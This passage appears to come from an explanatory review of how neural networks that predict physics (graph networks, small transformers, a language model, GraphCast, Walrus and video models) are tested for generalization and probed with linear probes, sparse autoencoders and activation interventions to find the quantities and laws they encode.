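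This explanation is an inference from the equations, and the paper does not test it. One test would be to give the transformer r² instead of r, which would leave the sequences unchanged but make the next value depend nonlinearly on the input. If the doublings then appeared in the wrong places, the straight-line explanation would be right. Either way, the transformer learned a good approximation to the map over a wider range than its training data. Whether that counts as learning the law depends on whether a law has to be a formula or can be any function that gives the right values.

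### What each kind of new case can rule out

A test can be far from the training data in several ways, and each rules out different explanations for a correct prediction. Testing with parameter values outside the training range, such as faster balls or longer pendulums, checks whether the network is copying its nearest training case. But a network can pass this test without having learned the law if the way it usually continues a curve happens to fit the new values.

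Adding bodies can instead test whether a graph network correctly adds up the contributions of the pairs. If the new bodies are no closer together or farther apart than those in training, the message function gets no distances outside its training range, and only the sum of the messages changes. A network with a slightly wrong force law could therefore pass, as long as the law was accurate at the training distances.

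Cranmer and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on an inverse-square force in three dimensions. They trained some networks on four bodies and others on six, then tested them on different numbers of bodies. When messages had more than three components, the error grew sharply with the number of bodies. Networks with two or three components generalized better. This fits their idea that larger messages let a network rely on a calculation that works only for the number of bodies in training.

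However, the good result with two components shows that a network can generalize relatively well to more bodies without having the complete force law in its messages. Cranmer and colleagues describe those messages as a projection of the force, so the messages leave out one of its three dimensions.

*A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics* (2016) tested extrapolation with bouncing balls of equal mass. The networks trained on worlds with three to five balls and were tested on worlds with six to eight. An object-based network predicted velocities with roughly a third to a tenth of the error of the comparison networks, whose predictions were badly wrong by the end of 50 steps.

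New combinations of familiar objects test whether a network has memorized whole scenes. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object that fall and collide, with four types in each scene, giving 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing. The table shows the share of generated videos that people judged to look physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
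| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest set already included every pair of object types, so seeing all the pairs was not enough. The improvement with 60 combinations may not mean that the model learned general rules from more varied scenes, because the test scenes had also become much more like the training scenes. Each test combination shared three of its four object types with at least seven training combinations. Each training combination also came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data increased along with the variety.

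*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, reports that scenes involving several laws in sequence are generally harder than scenes involving only one. A model has to start each event from the position and velocity that the previous event produced, so it may fail by losing track of them even if it can handle each law on its own.

Correct predictions for a new type of interaction, the most demanding change, are not evidence that the network learned the old force law. Learning only gravity would give a network no basis for predicting springs. It would need more general knowledge or have to infer the new behavior from the examples in its input. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports success of this kind. The researchers trained small transformers on one system and had them forecast a different one from a stretch of its past, repeating this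 for 100 pairs of systems.

Copying can explain at least some success on unfamiliar systems. *Context parroting* (2025) describes a simple method that finds an earlier stretch of the record resembling the most recent data and repeats what came next. This method forecast unseen chaotic systems more accurately than several leading forecasting models. The result shows that a new system can be forecast well without knowledge of its law, but it does not show that those models, or the small transformers, work by copying.

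| What is new in the test | What success can rule out | What could still explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter values | Copying the nearest training case | A curve that happens to continue correctly |
| Number of bodies | A calculation that works for only one number of bodies | A force law that is accurate only at familiar distances |
| Combinations of objects | Memorizing whole scenes | Joining memorized parts of scenes |
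| Type of interaction | Applying one memorized force law | Copying from the new system's own past |

A simulator lets researchers change one thing at a time. They could train a graph network on six bodies at distances between 1 and 10, then test it on ten bodies at the same distances and on six bodies at larger ones. If it failed only with more bodies, that would suggest that it combines the pairwise interactions incorrectly. If it failed only at larger distances, researchers could run the message function on single pairs to find where its force differs from the true one. They could also use symbolic regression on the message function's outputs at the training distances to check whether the network had learned the right law there.

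## What is found inside networks that predict physics without built-in structure?

Ordinary transformers and video models have no readable messages like those of a graph network, so researchers have to look for physics in their activations. If a probe can read a physical quantity from the activations, that is correlational evidence that the model uses it. Causal evidence comes from changing the activations and finding that the prediction changes as it would if the quantity had changed. The probes that found forces and ellipses in orbit models gave only correlational evidence.

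### A spring and a two-by-two matrix

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, looked for both kinds of evidence in very small networks. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and activation vectors of 2 to 32 numbers, to predict the motion of a weight on a frictionless spring. The weight follows the law x'' = −ω²x, where ω sets how fast it oscillates. Each of the 5,000 training sequences gave the position x and velocity v at 65 equally spaced times, and had its own ω and time step Δt. The networks had to predict the next position and velocity.

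The researchers considered three standard numerical methods. All of them start from the matrix A that turns the current state into its rate of change, since x' = v and v' = −ω²x. A linear multistep method estimates the next state from the rates of change at several recent moments. A Taylor expansion uses only the latest state and adds correction terms built from AΔt, (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on. The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), is the sum of all those terms, so it gives the exact answer. For the spring it is

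| | times x | times v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| next x | cos(ωΔt) | sin(ωΔt)/ω |
| next v | −ω sin(ωΔt) | cos(ωΔt) |

Take ω = 2 and Δt = 0.5, so that ωΔt = 1 radian. The four entries are then 0.540 and 0.421 in the first row, and −1.683 and 0.540 in the second. If the weight is at x = 0.5 with v = 1, one step gives

next x = 0.540 × 0.5 + 0.421 × 1 = 0.691

next v = −1.683 × 0.5 + 0.540 × 1 = −0.301

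The energy is proportional to v² + 4x², which is 2.0 both before and after the step. A Taylor expansion that stops at the cubic term gives 0.667 and −0.333, fairly close to the exact values. But the training data included values of ωΔt up to 2π, and at ωΔt = 5 the same expansion gives −11.5 for the first entry of the matrix instead of 0.284. Only the matrix exponential is accurate over the whole range.

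Each method multiplies the state by a characteristic matrix, and Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for claiming that a network uses it. First, a linear probe should be able to read the matrix from the activations. Second, networks that encode the matrix better should predict better. Third, the matrix should explain most of the variation in some layer's activations. Fourth, changing the matrix inside the network should produce the prediction that the changed matrix implies. The first two criteria are correlational, and the researchers call the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong.

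| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best probe score | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks with a successful intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential scores highest on every criterion, but the other two methods also score fairly well on the first three. This is unsurprising, because all three matrices depend only on ω and Δt, and a network that encodes one will partly encode the others. To check this, the researchers made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real networks, so their scores are not evidence that the networks used them.

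For the intervention, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the matrix alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average. This is a weak test, but the errors were also about ten times smaller than with the other two methods. When the researchers changed Δt in the matrix before reconstructing the activations, the networks predicted as if the time step had changed.

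A fourth method could also pass these tests. For a frictionless spring,

next x = 2 cos(ωΔt) x − previous x

holds exactly, and so does the same rule for v. It requires only one entry of the matrix, cos(ωΔt). Activations reconstructed from the whole matrix would still contain that entry, so the intervention would leave a network that uses this rule working. Changing the two sine entries while leaving the cosines alone would distinguish the two methods. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test this rule, though they acknowledge that the networks could be using other methods alongside the matrix exponential.

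The evidence is much weaker for a spring with friction. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in any layer's activations, about the same as the multistep method's 15%, and the paper gives no intervention score. Even the three matrices together explained less than a quarter of it. The networks still predicted well, and one trained only on oscillating motions could even continue motions with too much friction to oscillate. That network may have used a method not on the researchers' list.

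### What one layer of attention can compute

For very simple transformers, one can work out on paper which laws they are able to represent. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, did this for a single attention layer that predicts a lightly damped spring from its last two positions. The exact rule has the form

next x = a₁x + a₂ × previous x

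For a mass of 1 kg, a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and 25 measurements per second, the coefficients a₁ and a₂ are −0.435 and −0.980. A single head can only use positive weights, as in Ziming Liu's test of force-free motion, but it can multiply the weighted average by a negative number, so it can produce two negative coefficients. The trained network reproduced the oscillation. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a₁ is about 1.2 while a₂ is still −0.98. One head can't produce coefficients of opposite sign, and the network failed to reproduce the spring's natural frequency.

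Adding a second head solved the problem. The two heads' outputs were multiplied by 1.087 and −1.244, so one was added and the other subtracted. This is better evidence than a correlation because the algebra explains the failure and the design change confirms the explanation. It does not show how larger transformers with many heads predict oscillations.

Duthé and colleagues also tested whether attention can make up for missing measurements. They used a system of two masses and two springs, and gave the network only the first mass's position. Three successive readings were too few to recover both of the system's frequencies, but four were enough, as one would expect, since the system's state consists of four numbers (two positions and two velocities).

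Their next system was the Van der Pol oscillator, whose damping depends on its position:

x'' − 0.5(1 − x²)x' + x = 0

A network that received only the latest position had a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.00002 for the best transformer, which received five positions. In a version that passed only one number from attention to the output layers, that number differed at the same position depending on whether the oscillator was moving up or down. The output layers receive nothing else, so they must use this number to tell the two cases apart.

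A last test used simulated flow past a cylinder, which follows the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. The network predicted the velocity at one point from its recent values. The simulations differed in their Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. A network that did not receive this number still made fairly good one-step predictions, but its internal states for different flows overlapped. Reconstructing the whole flow from those states gave an error almost 70 times larger than with a network that received the Reynolds number. Part of that gap comes from giving the second network more information, but the result shows that a network can predict the next reading without identifying which flow it comes from.

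### Energy in a language model's activations

Language models can continue a physical trajectory without any training on the task. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses connected in a line by springs, over 32 to 512 time steps. The model then predicted the third mass's position for 32 more steps, given the true positions of the other two. Its predictions improved when the prompt covered more time steps.

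Song and colleagues correlated each activation with the system's kinetic, potential and total energy. The highest correlations were in the middle layers, and they increased with the length of the history. The correlations with the Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy) were also higher in larger models. As a control, they correlated the activations with random numbers on the same scale as the total energy, and found much lower correlations.

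That control may be too easy to beat. Total energy is constant along each trajectory, and the analysis of successful predictions used 20 trajectories, so there were only 20 different values to match. If each of a layer's thousands of activations also stayed roughly constant within a trajectory, the best few dozen could reach correlations of about 0.6 with total energy by chance. A fair control would use one random number per trajectory, because a new one at every step would be much harder to match by chance. The paper doesn't specify which it used.

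Kinetic and potential energy change from step to step, so correlations with them are better evidence. These correlations were also higher when the model predicted well than when it failed, while correlations with position showed the opposite pattern. But the failed models usually settled on a nearly constant output, so the researchers caution that the difference might be specific to that kind of failure.

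They also estimated how much each activation contributed to the predicted digits by multiplying the activation by its gradient (how much a small change in it would affect the digits' log-probability). In the middle layers, activations that correlated more strongly with energy tended to contribute more, but only in successful predictions. This links the activations to the output, which a correlation with energy alone can't do. But these activations may also carry other information, which could account for their contribution.

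Song and colleagues decided against an intervention because it is unclear how to construct a direction for a continuous quantity such as energy. If someone found one, using it to double the energy the model represents for an oscillation about rest should make the predicted swings √2 (about 1.4) times as wide, as doubling the energy does in the physical system.

### Turning a vortex or a storm up and down

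Researchers have intervened successfully on larger simulators. Duthé and colleagues describe a 2025 study of "physics steering" by Rio Alexa Fear and others, in which a large model trained on physical simulations encoded features such as vorticity (the local spin of a fluid) and diffusion (the gradual spreading of a substance or of heat) as single directions in its activations. Adding one of these directions while the model was running induced the corresponding phenomenon in its prediction, and subtracting the direction suppressed it. These changes in the predicted flow are causal evidence that the directions affect the model's predictions.

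MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, intervened on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast is a graph network with 36.7 million weights, but its nodes are points on a mesh around the earth, and its messages are not designed to be forces. It learned from about 40 years of reconstructed weather. The atmosphere follows known laws of fluid motion and heat, but these data combine measurements with a physical model, so they don't provide the exact ground truth that a simulator does.

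The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's activation vectors, which have 512 numbers each. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. This dictionary had 4,096 features, and each approximation could use at most 32. One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cyclone locations it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.48. The best score for any one of the 512 numbers was 0.01.

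A feature like this might only detect strong rotation at certain latitudes, without representing anything else about a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore strengthened and weakened the feature while GraphCast was making a forecast, and the predicted storms became stronger and weaker accordingly. They also checked a conservation law and the balance of forces, and report that the altered storms were physically consistent. The force check matters because a crude edit could have raised the wind speed without lowering the pressure to match.

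How much a single cyclone feature stands out varies with the autoencoder's random starting point. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, each with a different starting point. The F1 score of the best feature for a cyclone's position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. In one autoencoder this feature was far ahead of the second-best, while in another the two were nearly equal. Information about position and pressure was spread over several features each time, though not the same ones. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position. This would be expected if the layers gradually move the storm forward, but the evidence is only correlational.

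### Twenty thousand features in Walrus

Walrus is a model trained on simulations from many areas of physics, mostly of fluids, and apparently the one used for physics steering. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics* (2026), Rosenfeld and Sonnewald applied a sparse autoencoder to one of Walrus's layers and got more than 20,000 features. They tested it on shear flow, where neighboring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. They used enstrophy, the squared vorticity summed over the whole flow, to decide which features to examine.

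Some groups of features played similar roles in several versions of the shear flow, but not consistently, and they did not match the standard ways physicists break a flow into parts. Walrus made systematic errors, sometimes spreading energy and structures out too much and sometimes concentrating them too much. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald connected some of these errors to changes in which features were active. It remained unclear whether the irregular pattern in the features came from Walrus or from the analysis, which covered one layer with one kind of tool. The cyclone results suggest that training several autoencoders and seeing which groups of features recur is one way to find out.

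This is consistent with the steering result, because steering along a direction can reliably increase vorticity even if Walrus doesn't divide up a whole flow the way a physicist would.

### Motion spread over many dimensions

Video models seem to encode motion quite differently. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined large models that turn video into activations but do not generate video. They simulated a ball that moved without friction in one of eight directions, at either constant velocity or constant acceleration. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction well only from about a third of the way through the network.

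To see how many dimensions the direction of motion occupied, the researchers trained a linear probe, deleted the directions in activation space that it used, and trained another on what remained. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the probes stopped working. Steering the activations toward a chosen direction of motion had little effect with a single probe. When they steered with 20 probes together, the direction read by a new probe, trained on other videos, differed from the chosen one by 11.9 degrees on average, compared with 82.9 degrees without steering.

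Joseph and colleagues contrast this with the single directions of physics steering and conclude that whether a model has compact physical variables depends on its training data and objective. However, their counting method can make a simple signal look high-dimensional. Suppose one activation is s + n and another is n, where s is the signal and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers s exactly. Deleting the direction it used leaves the average of the two activations, s/2 + n, and another probe can still partly recover s from that. The method therefore counts two dimensions for one signal, although deleting only the first activation would have removed it. By the same reasoning, deleting two well-chosen directions, one for the sine of the ball's angle and one for the cosine, would remove everything that a linear probe could recover.

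The steering directions came from the same probes, which may be part of the reason 20 were needed. Beckmann and colleagues instead edited the taxi model using differences between average activations, and a single edit usually changed the predicted turn. Trying the same kind of edit on the ball videos would make the comparison fairer.

The two steering experiments also measured different things. Physics steering changed a predicted flow. The video experiment changed what a probe read from the activations, so it does not show that the model would have predicted a different motion. Better causal evidence comes from another experiment, in which Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches and frames in the layers where direction first becomes readable. The probe's R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed, from 33.7% to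 33.1%. Computing direction therefore requires local comparisons in those layers.

### Quantities with a name and without one

All the probes above tested for quantities that the researchers could already calculate, such as the ball's direction. *Position* (2025) distinguishes this kind of search, which takes a known concept as input, from one that has to produce an unknown concept as output. It argues that sparse autoencoders remain promising for discovering unknown concepts, even where other methods work better for known ones.

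An autoencoder doesn't label the features it produces, however, so someone still has to interpret them. MacMillan and Ouellette found two features that followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no sea ice data. This is close to discovering a hidden variable. But the researchers could identify the features only because they had a record of sea ice to compare them with. Without it, they would have had a map that changed with the seasons and no obvious way to tell what it represented.

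Even with the record, the match is only a correlation. Many things near the poles, including temperature and daylight, rise and fall once a year, so a feature that followed any of them would also roughly follow the ice. Checking the feature in years with unusually little ice for the season would be a better test. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights and found daily and seasonal cycles there too, because the weather data contain them. A seasonal cycle alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything, although the trained model's features matched weather patterns much better than the random model's did.

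Sorting thousands of features also tends to steer the search toward known quantities. Ranking Walrus's features by enstrophy makes the list manageable, but it favors features related to a quantity physicists already measure. A feature for a useful quantity unrelated to enstrophy could rank low.

### From a feature to an equation

A feature that researchers can steer gives them at most a variable. An equation also specifies how the variable changes and what it depends on. In a two-dimensional fluid of constant density, with no outside forces that create spin, the vorticity ζ obeys

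∂ζ/∂t = −u ∂ζ/∂x − w ∂ζ/∂y + ν(∂²ζ/∂x² + ∂²ζ/∂y²)

where u and w are the fluid's velocities in the x and y directions and ν is its viscosity. The first two terms on the right describe how the flow carries vorticity along, and the last one describes how viscosity spreads it out. A direction that adds vorticity to a prediction doesn't reveal whether the model follows any of these terms. To test the last one, researchers could add a single round vortex to still fluid and let the model run. For a vortex with a bell-shaped profile, the squared radius should grow by 4ν per unit of time. If it grew at a different rate, the model would have a usable feature for vorticity but the wrong law for it.

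The matrix in the oscillator study comes closer to an equation, because one can calculate the law from it. Dividing the lower-left entry by the upper-right one gives −ω². In the example above, −1.683/0.421 is −4.0, so the law is x'' = −4x. But Kantamneni and colleagues wrote down the matrix formula first, then checked whether the networks encoded it. None of their three candidates fit well for the spring with friction, so they had no formula for how the networks predicted its motion accurately.

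Symbolic regression can produce a formula that nobody has written down, as it did with the messages in graph networks. The design of those networks had already separated out a function with a few known inputs and one output. In a transformer, researchers would first have to choose which features to treat as inputs and which as the output. 20,000 features form about 200 million pairs, and most physical laws involve more than two quantities.
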